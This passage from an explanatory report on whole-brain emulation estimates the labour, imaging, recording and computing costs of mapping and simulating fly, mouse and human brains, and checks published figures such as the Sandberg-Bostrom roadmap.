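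Image quality also matters, because missing slices and other defects cause many of the errors that people have to fix. In a newer set of mouse hippocampus images, proofreading was five times more efficient for one type of pyramidal axon. Using 8 hours instead of 40 in the same calculation gives 65,000 person-years. This result and the earlier one fall on either side of Wellcome's 100,000, so its average looks reasonable for a mixture of easy and hard cells.

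However, a more complete map takes more labour. The 40 hours cover only the local branches, but a whole-brain map also has to follow axons into distant regions. Many axons in the human sample can't be followed that far because the sample is a thin slab and they run out of the tissue. A project must also decide when a neuron is finished, since reattaching every small twig takes far more labour than getting the main branches right. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a million fragments in the male fly dataset that nobody had examined.

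As another rough check, the fly's 33 person-years of proofreading scale up to 17,000 for a mouse if the work is proportional to the number of neurons. If it is proportional to brain volume, the total is about 360,000 person-years, or 940,000 with the smaller fly brain that Collins and colleagues assume. The total length of wiring probably depends more on brain volume than on the number of neurons, so 17,000 looks too low unless the software improves.

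### How fast the labour is falling

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from preparing the sample to correcting the result. The total for the worm's 302 neurons was about $5 million. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron, 165 times less. But a fish larva has a tiny brain with short axons, so $100 may be optimistic for a mammal. Even at that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

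The largest recent improvement is PATHFINDER, a system from Google and its collaborators. It first segments the images into fragments and generates many possible ways of joining them. A second network, which sees a larger region, then assesses whether each assembly looks like a real neuron. The larger view helps because a false junction can look correct up close but produce an axon with an impossible shape.

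PATHFINDER's developers tested it on a dataset containing all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. The images were high quality because an ion beam removed very thin layers of tissue between scans. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many axon errors as the best earlier system, and its developers calculated that people could proofread up to 84 times faster. They got this figure by comparing their result with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, so it is a projection from one small block to a brain containing many other kinds of tissue. Nobody has proofread a whole mouse brain at that speed.

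If the full gain applied to Wellcome's estimate, the work would fall from 100,000 person-years to 1,200, which 120 people could finish in ten years. The 1.4 million person-years in the bottom row of the table would fall to 17,000.

Other tools handle particular parts of the job. *Autoproof* learns from past human corrections to rank the remaining candidate joins. In tests on the male fly, it could obtain 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort. From the million unexamined fragments, it proposed 200,000 joins that were accurate enough to accept without review. *Probe-EM* (2026), which needs no training on the new dataset, reduced manual proofreading time by 33.4%.

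Multiplying these gains would overstate the progress, because the tools may well fix the same easy errors. If PATHFINDER has already joined the obvious fragments, *Autoproof* has fewer left to find, and people still have to fix the hard cases.

Researchers are also building larger training sets from past proofreading. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested general-purpose language models on correcting splits and detecting merges. For *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues collected 716,485 expert decisions from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue and trained one network on both tasks. They still describe proofreading as the slowest step in making a connectome, which suggests that PATHFINDER has not yet removed that bottleneck.

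### Barcodes

All these tools rely on the shape of a neuron and its surroundings. Barcoding also lets software recognise a neuron by the mixture of proteins inside it, even across a gap in the images. While the animal is alive, viruses carry genes into its neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination of proteins, which researchers later read with a microscope.

An early version, Brainbow, produced about 100 distinguishable colours in 2007. E11 Bio's system, PRISM, uses 18 proteins, each present or absent, which gives 2^18 (262,144) possible barcodes. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as those of earlier multicolour methods.

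Even so, a mouse has about 270 neurons for every possible barcode. Duplicates cause little trouble when they are far apart, since their positions tell the two cells apart. The risk is greatest for neurons that touch. Suppose each neuron is connected to 5,000 others and all barcodes are equally common. The chance that at least one of those partners has the same barcode is

5,000 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 1.9%.

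With 25 proteins there would be 34 million barcodes, and the chance would fall to 0.015%. That would still affect about 12 million neurons in a human brain, close to the 10 million that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate. They consider this tolerable compared with the errors in current electron microscope maps.

Delivering the barcodes is harder than having enough of them. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The proteins also have to spread evenly along each axon, or its far end will seem to carry a different barcode from the cell body. Living neurons must make the proteins, so the method cannot label a brain donated after death. Mapping a particular person's brain would require delivering genes throughout it while the person was alive.

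Payne predicted in December 2024 that barcoding, cheaper microscopes and more efficient software could together cut the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold within five years. The plan required barcode diversity and imaged volume to grow about tenfold every year. If proofreading is 95% of the cost, eliminating it would cut the total only 20-fold, so the other costs would also have to fall fivefold.

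### Maps finished and under way in late 2026

The largest complete connectome by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the product of a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Experts at Janelia checked and labelled the neurons. *Autoproof* estimates that manually proofreading a reconstruction of this kind takes 50 to 100 person-years, or 0.6 to 1.2 hours per neuron in the male fly.

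| Tissue | Size | Status | Published labour or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million synapses | complete, October 2024 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 neurons, 125 million synapses | complete, September 2026 | 50–100 person-years of proofreading |
| Larval zebrafish brain | whole brain | proofreading under way | roughly $100 per neuron |
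| Mouse cortex (MICrONS) | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | about 1,700 neurons fully proofread by 2025 | $100 million programme |
| Mouse hippocampus | 10–15 mm³, 2–3% of the brain | under way | none found |
| Human cortex | 1 mm³, about 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons proofread at release | over 3.5 hours per neuron |

The male fly map has a fifth more neurons than the female map but more than twice as many synapses. The nerve cord is unlikely to account for all the extra synapses, so the two projects probably detected or counted synapses differently.

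Nobody has a complete mouse connectome. Princeton University (2025) reported that proofreading of the MICrONS block was continuing, and The New York Times gives the programme's budget as $100 million. That money also paid for recording the living mouse's brain activity and developing the methods, so dividing it by the number of neurons would be a poor guide to the price of the next cubic millimetre. The hippocampus project, a collaboration that includes Google, Harvard and Princeton, is the next large step. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still listed a map of part of the mouse brain as future work.

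A separate group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge received a Wellcome grant in 2024 to map whole vertebrate brains, with the mouse as a later goal, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. By contrast, The Transmitter reports that Davi Bock's $19 million effort will make many smaller maps for comparison instead of attempting another, larger "Mount Everest" connectome.

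### The computing bill

Researchers rarely publish how much computing segmentation takes. Teams used thousands of Google's specialised AI chips on the human cortex sample, but the total computing can't be calculated without knowing how long the chips ran. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard for reporting FLOP per unit of volume, and recommend adopting one.

The budget for a mouse brain allows a rough estimate. Payne's $800 million for alignment and segmentation, spread over 500 mm³, is $1.6 million per cubic millimetre. Assume that all of it buys computing at $2 per chip-hour, and that each chip sustains 10^14 FLOP/s. Then one cubic millimetre takes

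- $1.6 million ÷ $2 = 800,000 chip-hours
- 800,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Payne also says that newer segmentation methods cost 10 to 100 times less. If the larger saving sets the lower bound, the assumed range is 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP per cubic millimetre, or 8,000 to 800,000 chip-hours. The range is about 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for a whole mouse brain and about 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP for a human brain.

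These numbers could easily be off by another order of magnitude. Some of the $800 million presumably pays for staff, storage and moving data, so the amount of computing would be smaller than the total suggests. It would be larger if a project ran the segmentation several times as its software improved, which it might. Storage can also be a serious expense. Payne, again citing Wellcome, puts the cost of keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion.

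### If AI does the proofreading

One argument made in 2026 is that sufficiently capable AI will make tracing and proofreading almost free, leaving the physical work of preparing and scanning tissue as the limit on human brain emulation. This can be tested with the estimates above. The table scales Payne's proofreading cost for a mouse by the number of neurons and the other mouse costs by volume. The human imaging cost is for the fleet of 91-beam electron microscopes needed to finish in ten years, including maintenance.

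| Item | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, Wellcome's rate | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Proofreading, 84 times faster | $80–250 million | $100–310 billion |
| Imaging | $300 million | $230–330 billion |
| Alignment and segmentation | $8–800 million | $19 billion–1.9 trillion |

For the mouse, PATHFINDER's full gain would make proofreading cheaper than imaging. Segmentation could then be the most expensive item, at up to $800 million. The total would fall only 7- to 16-fold, because faster proofreading doesn't reduce the cost of imaging or segmentation. Imaging becomes the main cost only if the cheaper segmentation methods also work on a whole brain.

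An 84-fold gain would still leave about 1.5 million person-years of proofreading for a human brain, costing roughly as much as the microscopes. Software would need to improve about another tenfold to make labour a minor cost. That seems quite achievable, since AI is improving fast and every proofread neuron adds training data. But it hadn't happened by September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain wrote that even a fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

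Some errors may also remain even with better software. If the laboratory loses several slices in a row, two axons may enter the gap and two leave it, with nothing in the images to show how they match up. A more capable AI would guess better, but checking its guess would require barcodes or another source of information. People would also need to proofread a random sample of neurons to measure the error rate, though that costs far less than checking all of them.

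AI does not remove the need to treat tissue chemically before imaging it. One expansion protocol takes four to five days from preserving a piece of tissue to imaging it. More equipment lets a laboratory treat more pieces at once, but each piece still has to go through the same steps.

Better tracing would also make scanning cheaper. If software could follow the thinnest axons at a resolution of 15 nm instead of 10 nm, a microscope would record only 30% as many voxels. At the same recording speed, the cost of imaging a human brain would fall from $230–330 billion to about $70–100 billion.

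## Measurements that a wiring map does not supply

Suppose a laboratory has imaged a brain, traced every neuron and corrected the errors. A modeller who wants to run the result as an emulation still needs several things that electron microscope images mostly lack:

- how strongly each synapse acts on the receiving neuron, and after what delay
- which ion channels each neuron has, since these set its threshold and how fast it recovers after a spike
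- how much current passes through gap junctions, the pores that connect some neurons directly
- which neuromodulators are present (chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and change how many neurons respond)
- the learning rules by which activity strengthens or weakens synapses

Microscopes can show gap junctions, although Zanichelli and colleagues note that existing maps often capture them incompletely. A still image cannot show a learning rule, because the rule describes change over time. An emulation without learning rules might start with the original brain's memories but could never form new ones.

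Neuromodulators are a particularly large gap. The worm *C. elegans* has over 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, and biologists have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. Some of these signals pass between neurons that share no synapse, so the wiring diagram doesn't show their route. When Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Yet no worm simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey includes neuropeptides.

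### Why recordings do not settle the values

A model's unknown values can be estimated by recording a living brain and adjusting them until the model produces the same activity. This is called fitting, and often more than one set of values fits. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B, which always fire together in the recording and jointly raise its voltage by 4 units. Their synaptic weights could be 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3. All three versions match the recording, but they produce different voltages when A fires alone.

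Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In a simple point neuron model, which treats a neuron as a single unit with no shape, doubling both every incoming weight and the distance from resting voltage to threshold leaves every spike unchanged. The ambiguity is harmful when two models match all the recorded data but behave differently in a new situation.

Even in a tiny circuit, widely different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties can produce almost the same rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed this by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls stomach muscles in crustaceans.

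Recording for longer may not help. A recent set of worm experiments recorded about 150 neurons for 16 minutes per animal at 1.7 samples per second. That is roughly 245,000 numbers per worm, or about 50 for each of its 5,000 chemical synapses. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that recorded worm activity has only about 30 dimensions, meaning that about 30 independent patterns account for what the recordings reliably measure. Most of the 245,000 numbers are therefore redundant or noise.

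Experimenters can resolve the ambiguity by making A fire alone, using optogenetics, which adds genes that make chosen neurons respond to light. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this systematically for the whole worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. If each neuron needed only one 30-second test, testing them one at a time would take 2.5 hours for a worm, 49 days for a fly, 67 years for a mouse and 82,000 years for a human. Stimulating many distant neurons at once would shorten this, as long as experimenters could tell their effects apart.

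### The worm, forty years on

Researchers still do not accept any model of *C. elegans* as a full emulation, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped about ten more individuals since the first wiring diagram in 1986.

Recordings of the worm C. elegans capture only about half of its neurons at once, and individual neurons are hard to track because the worm's body bends as it moves. Direct electrical measurements exist for only a few of its ion channels, so OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, had to fill in the rest using data from related channels in other species.

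BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 neurons in detail, along with a body and its surroundings. Its developers checked five of those neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others values according to their function. They then used software to search for synaptic strengths that reproduced recorded activity, though several sets of strengths may fit the same activity. The model reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive chemical, but not the rest of its behaviour.

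Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to 40 or 50% of their synaptic connections. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity therefore has a built-in error.

Another approach is to train models on recordings alone, without the wiring. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings of 284 worms from eight datasets and trained several kinds of neural network to predict activity at the next time step, about 0.67 seconds ahead. Only recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, predicted better than a rule that copies the current activity.

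For the best type of network, each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57 (2^0.65). The networks could predict about 20 steps before drifting away from the real activity. From the scaling trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that reaching 180 steps, or two minutes, would take about 30 times as much data, equivalent to recordings from 8,400 worms.

These numbers fit a simple assumption, that a prediction lasts nine times as long if the error is nine times smaller:

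9^(1/0.65) ≈ 29, and 29 × 284 ≈ 8,300 worms.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.40, the value Simeon and colleagues found for their worst type of network, the same calculation gives about 69,000 worms. The assumption itself is probably too generous, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If an error doubled every ten steps, making it nine times smaller would extend the prediction by only about 32 steps, not 160.

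Still, 8,400 worms could plausibly be recorded. At 16 minutes each, the recordings would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a working year for one microscope. The harder problem is that a network trained this way predicts activity without reproducing the connections that cause it, so even a very accurate one would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Neurons times samples per second

To compare recordings of different brains, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of samples per second, counting at most 200 samples per second for each neuron. A complete recording of a mouse brain would therefore need

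70 million × 200 = 1.4 × 10^10 samples per second.

The recordings that cover the most neurons use calcium imaging. The neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike, and a microscope films the glow. The signal is slow, and most of these recordings take between 1 and 30 samples per second. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to voltage and can detect single spikes, but it covers fewer neurons.

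| | Samples per second needed | Leading recordings | Samples per second achieved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 60,000 | 150 neurons at 1.7 per second | 260 | 240-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 2 × 10^7 | 70,000 neurons at 1 per second | 70,000 | 290-fold |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 2 × 10^7 | 25,000–33,000 neurons at 200 per second | 5–6.6 million | 3- to 4-fold |
| Fruit fly | 2.8 × 10^7 | about 50,000 neurons at 10 per second | 500,000 | 56-fold |
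| Mouse | 1.4 × 10^10 | 1 million neurons at 2 per second | 2 million | 7,000-fold |
| Human | 1.7 × 10^13 | small spots during medical treatment | no comparable figure | over 8 million-fold, even at the mouse's rate |

The fly row assumes that a recording of the top third of the brain covers about a third of its neurons. The mouse row assumes two samples per second, which is near the slow end for calcium imaging. Electrodes do almost as well by this measure, since recording 5,000 neurons at 200 samples per second gives 1 million samples per second in total. The voltage result for zebrafish is the most encouraging, but it comes from a single fish with its head held still.

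Storing the data would be easy by comparison. At two bytes per sample, an hour of complete recording from a mouse would fill about 100 terabytes, a ten-thousandth of the space needed for images of the same brain.

Recording capacity has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling about every 2.6 years. At that pace, closing the 7,000-fold gap for the mouse would take about 33 years. On an older trend, in which the number of neurons recorded at once doubled every 7.4 years, it would take 95 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) likewise estimates that whole-brain recording in mice is between two decades and a century away. All these projections assume that physical limits will not prevent further growth.

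### Heat, light and space

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examines how limits on the heat and foreign objects a living brain can tolerate constrain recording every neuron in a mouse. It assumes 1,000 samples per second per neuron, instead of 200, to time spikes to the millisecond. With 75 million neurons and one bit per sample, that comes to 7.5 × 10^10 bits per second.

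Heat is the first limit. A mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts of extra power before it warms by 2 °C, the most that the analysis allows. Its own neurons use about 15 milliwatts. Dividing the 40 milliwatts among all the samples leaves half a trillionth of a joule to sense, process and transmit each one. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that implanted electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than they were in 2013. Compression could help, since a neuron that fires five times a second produces only about 45 bits per second.

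Wired electrodes avoid much of the heating because their electronics can stay outside the skull, but they take up space in the brain. A neuron's electrical signal fades so quickly with distance that an electrode can't detect it beyond about 130 micrometres. Covering a mouse brain at that range would take 130,000 recording sites, each picking up about 800 neurons, and no software can separate that many overlapping signals. At 100 neurons per site, which is near the theoretical limit, it would take 750,000 sites. At 10 per site, which is what software could manage in 2013, it would take 7.5 million. The electrodes would have to fit into 1% of the brain's volume without cutting important connections or blood vessels.

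Light scatters after travelling 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue, while a mouse brain is several millimetres thick. Infrared light travels deeper, but using it to make every neuron glow many times a second would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments. Magnetic resonance imaging reaches the whole brain, but the movement of water molecules limits it to details of about 40 micrometres, which is larger than most neurons.

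One idea that does fit within the physical limits is to have each neuron write its activity into a strand of DNA, which researchers would read after the animal's death. As of 2013, nobody had demonstrated this in neurons, and keeping the strands synchronised to the millisecond looked very difficult.

Marblestone and colleagues call these figures first approximations. Electronics have improved since then, but the opacity of brain tissue and its sensitivity to heat still limit recording. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

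### Inferring function from structure

If nobody can record every neuron in a mammal, researchers would have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules for these predictions in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can record most of the brain and then map the same animal. Modellers would then apply the rules to a mouse or human connectome. This shifts the work from recording living mammals to examining dead tissue, which has fewer physical limits because the tissue can stay under a microscope for years.

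The best evidence that it could work in mammals concerns synaptic strength. Holler and colleagues, in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), measured signals between connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion to size, so a scan good enough for a connectome may already provide a usable estimate of each synapse's strength.

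But this evidence comes from one kind of connection, between excitatory neurons in one part of the cortex. It is not known whether the same rule holds for inhibitory synapses or other brain regions. Synapse size also doesn't show when a neuron will fire, how neuromodulators alter it, or how it will learn. The protein labels used in expansion microscopy might fill some of these gaps.

Rules learned from flies may not carry over to mammals. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that brains vary little from one fly to the next and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what mammalian cortex does.

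### What the fly models predict

Flies provide the clearest test so far of how much wiring alone can do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. As Mineault explains, all the neurons have the same settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses times a single constant for the whole brain, and the likely chemical messenger determines whether it is positive or negative. The modellers found the constant by trial and error.

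This is a very crude description of a brain, but it works surprisingly well. When the modellers switched on taste neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding. It also identified neurons involved in grooming the antennae. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of an announcement by the company Eon Systems, says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu has since joined Eon, so this isn't an independent assessment. Feeding and grooming are also a small part of a fly's behaviour, since automated analysis of its movements has distinguished over 100 behavioural states.

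A second model covers the part of the fly brain that processes vision. Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The trained network agreed with measurements of living flies from 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used in training. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* cites the model as a sign that structure does reveal something about function. The model's developers, writing for Machine Learning for Science (2024), list neuromodulation, electrical synapses and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the details it omits.

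Both models predict which neurons respond to a stimulus. Predicting what a whole brain will do next is harder, and ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, was designed to measure progress on it. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for two hours while it saw nine kinds of visual scene. Models are trained on eight of these and tested on the ninth. For the unfamiliar scene, one leading model predicted the next second of activity better than activity further ahead, and training it on two other fish first did not help. Researchers are also mapping this fish's wiring. Once the map is finished, modellers can add it to their models and measure how much the predictions improve.

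### Fly brains playing computer games

In 2026, fly models attracted a much wider audience. In the spring, Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed a version of Shiu's model controlling a simulated body. After the release of the male fly connectome in September, programmers connected it to computer games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons and the resulting activity moves the player. Damage in the game sends a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal. When the fly model controlled Mario in *Super Mario 64*, he ran into walls.

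These demonstrations show that a single programmer can now run a model with the wiring of a whole fly nervous system. They are much weaker evidence that the model behaves like a fly. The programmer has to decide which neurons receive the picture and which control the game's buttons, and many projects train additional software to translate between the model and the game. That software can learn the game without relying on the fly model. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate lack a genuine loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained on one song, made little use of its visual input and could not play other songs.

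Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem by building a deliberately meaningless animal. They connected a worm's wiring to a fly's simulated body. They assigned signals from the fly's 148 body sensors at random to the worm's sensory neurons, and used a trained network to convert the worm's motor activity into commands for six legs. The creature walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the added software.

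A simple check for any of these demonstrations is to shuffle the connections, retrain the added software and see whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the fly's wiring contributed nothing. Shiu's predictions about feeding are more persuasive than a game because they concern particular neurons and experimenters can test them in living flies.

### The missing cost of fitting

Estimates for emulation usually cover scanning the brain, tracing it and running the finished copy. Zanichelli and colleagues' computing figures, for instance, apply to a model whose values are already known. The published totals do not include the work of finding those values.

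The computing part of that job can be roughly estimated. Fitting means running the model against a recording, calculating how to adjust each value, and repeating. The calculation typically costs about twice as much as the run itself, so each pass costs three times as much as running the model alone. With two hours of recordings, as in ZAPBench, and 500 passes, the maximum that Simeon and colleagues allowed, the total is

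2 hours × 500 × 3 = 3,000 hours

of running the model in real time, or 125 days. This holds for a brain of any size. At about 10^14 FLOP/s, one of the lower estimates for running a mouse brain, it comes to 10^21 FLOP, at most a thousandth of the earlier estimate for segmenting the images. With 1,000 hours of recordings, the same fit would take as much computing as running the model for 171 years. Modellers would also have to repeat it for every design they wanted to compare.

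The cost of the experiments is harder to estimate. For a worm, they might occupy a few microscopes for a few years. For a mouse, no existing instrument could collect a complete set of recordings, so there is no unit cost from which to calculate a total. Published totals for emulating a mouse or a human are therefore minimums, and nobody knows how far below the true cost they are. If structure and molecular labels predict function well, the missing amount may be little more than the cost of research on small animals and a more elaborate scan. If they don't, a human emulation would need recordings that nobody can make with current technology. Estimates for a connectome are unaffected because mapping one doesn't require simulating the brain's activity.

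## Computation needed to run an emulation

Once a brain model is complete, it needs a computer fast enough to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the required speed in their 2008 roadmap by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP/s = parts to simulate × FLOP per part per step × steps per second.

A step is the amount of brain time the program simulates between recalculations of the model. A model of neuron groups can use steps of 10 milliseconds, while one that tracks single molecules needs steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. The table gives the roadmap's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time.

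| Level | Smallest thing represented | Parts | FLOP per part | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| 4 | spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 petabytes |
| 5 | voltages and ion channels in segments of neurons | 10^15 segments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10 petabytes |
| 6 | concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 values | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 1 exabyte |
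| 8 | states of protein complexes | 10^20 values | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 100 exabytes |
| 9 | locations of protein complexes | 10^21 values | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 1 zettabyte |
| 10 | single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 310,000 zettabytes |

The roadmap estimates that emulation at level 7, which adds protein concentrations, needs 10^26 FLOP/s. It gives no estimate for the two coarsest levels or for level 11 (quantum interactions).

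No foreseeable machine could run a level 10 emulation. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 25 orders of magnitude too few. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They consider atom-level simulation unrealistic even for a single neuron.

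An emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates roughly 10^14 FLOP/s for the body and several times that for a convincing environment. Together they would need nearly as much computation as the brain at level 3, but very little compared with the brain at level 4 or more detailed levels.

### Checking two of the rows

Most rows follow from their own inputs, but levels 4 and 5 do not. At level 4, the inputs give

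10^15 connections × 10 FLOP × 10^3 steps = 10^19 FLOP/s,

ten times the printed figure. The printed 10^18 would be right if each connection cost 1 FLOP per step.

At level 5, the roadmap gives the cost as 10^3 FLOP "per ms per compartment", where a compartment is a segment of a neuron with its own voltage and ion channels. This is close to the 1,200 FLOP per millisecond that it lists for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. There are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so the total should be

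10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP × 10^3 milliseconds = 10^21 FLOP/s.

The roadmap instead multiplies by 10^4 steps per second, as if the 1,000 FLOP covered only a tenth of a millisecond. It also counts computation per compartment at level 5 but per individual value at level 6. Each compartment has ten values, so counting per value at level 5 would give 10^23.

With the two corrections, levels 4 and 5 differ by two orders of magnitude instead of four. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable" and note that a tenfold error moves their predicted dates by only about five years. Choosing the wrong level would change those dates far more.

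### How much detail is enough

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants took an informal poll on which level an emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, expected that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to include everything that ion channels and proteins contribute.

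This is weak evidence. The roadmap gives no tally and lists only thirteen participants in its acknowledgements, all invited by the organisers. They had no working emulation of any animal to learn from, so their answers were informed guesses. Even if the consensus is right, it leaves a range of seven orders of magnitude, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

A better test would be to model the same piece of tissue at several levels of detail and see when the behaviour changes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until it stops working. A comparison they cite provides some evidence of this kind for single neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 features of how real neurons fire, using 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich, with two variables, reproduces 21 features using 13 FLOP per millisecond. But the comparison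 covers only the cell body's response to a current, not what the dendrites do with their inputs.

### The 2025 recalculation

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated how much computation two models require. The less demanding one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same kind as in Shiu's fly model, with synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The more demanding one divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and its synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model can form lasting memories, and both leave out neuromodulators and glia.

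For a mouse, they put the cost at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. With 70 million neurons, this gives

- speed: 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^14
- memory: 1 to 2 terabytes.

The upper figure of 4 million FLOP/s per neuron is far below the roadmap's level 5 figure of 10^11. Two causes explain nearly all of this 25,000-fold difference. The roadmap gives each neuron about 10,000 compartments, one for every synapse, while the 2025 model has five, which accounts for a factor of 2,000. The roadmap also confuses steps with milliseconds, which accounts for another factor of ten. The number of compartments therefore affects the estimate most. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five are enough in many situations, but a specialist told them that a highly detailed model could need hundreds.

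If the requirements scale in proportion to the number of neurons, emulating a human brain would need 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. This assumes that human and mouse neurons have similar numbers of synapses.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

These low figures are possible only if the program skips most synapses at most time steps. At four bytes per value, 15 kilobytes holds 3,750 values, most of them presumably for synapses. Simulations usually take a step every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. Even at one operation per value, updating all 3,750 values at every step would take 37.5 million FLOP/s, over a hundred times the lower figure for a mouse neuron.

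A time-based program does update everything at every step. For a human brain, using the roadmap's 10 FLOP per connection, the synapses alone would need

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 10^4 steps = 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' conclusion that a time-based human emulation would need a very large cluster, but one no more powerful than xAI's Colossus. The first 100,000 chips of Colossus could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, though only at 16-bit precision.

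An event-driven program recalculates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each synapse receives one spike a second, the program updates it once a second instead of 10,000 times, and the computation for all synapses falls to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Most of the remaining computation is for the neurons. The program must still update five-compartment neurons at every step because their voltages change continuously, so the total falls only to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It could fall further with point neurons.

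Event-driven updates save less computation as neurons fire more often, and the program also has to track when and where each spike is due. In a large, densely connected network, this tracking can use up much of the computation saved. Graphics chips (GPUs) do most of the computing in modern clusters, and most software for them lacks good support for event-driven updates.

### Memory and links between chips

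Memory is now a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to simulating a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that a single Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 chip from Nvidia, can calculate fast enough for their mouse model. But each chip has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes four to eight of them. Their scaled-up human model would need 26 to 340 chips for the arithmetic, at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, but 4,500 to 9,000 for the memory.

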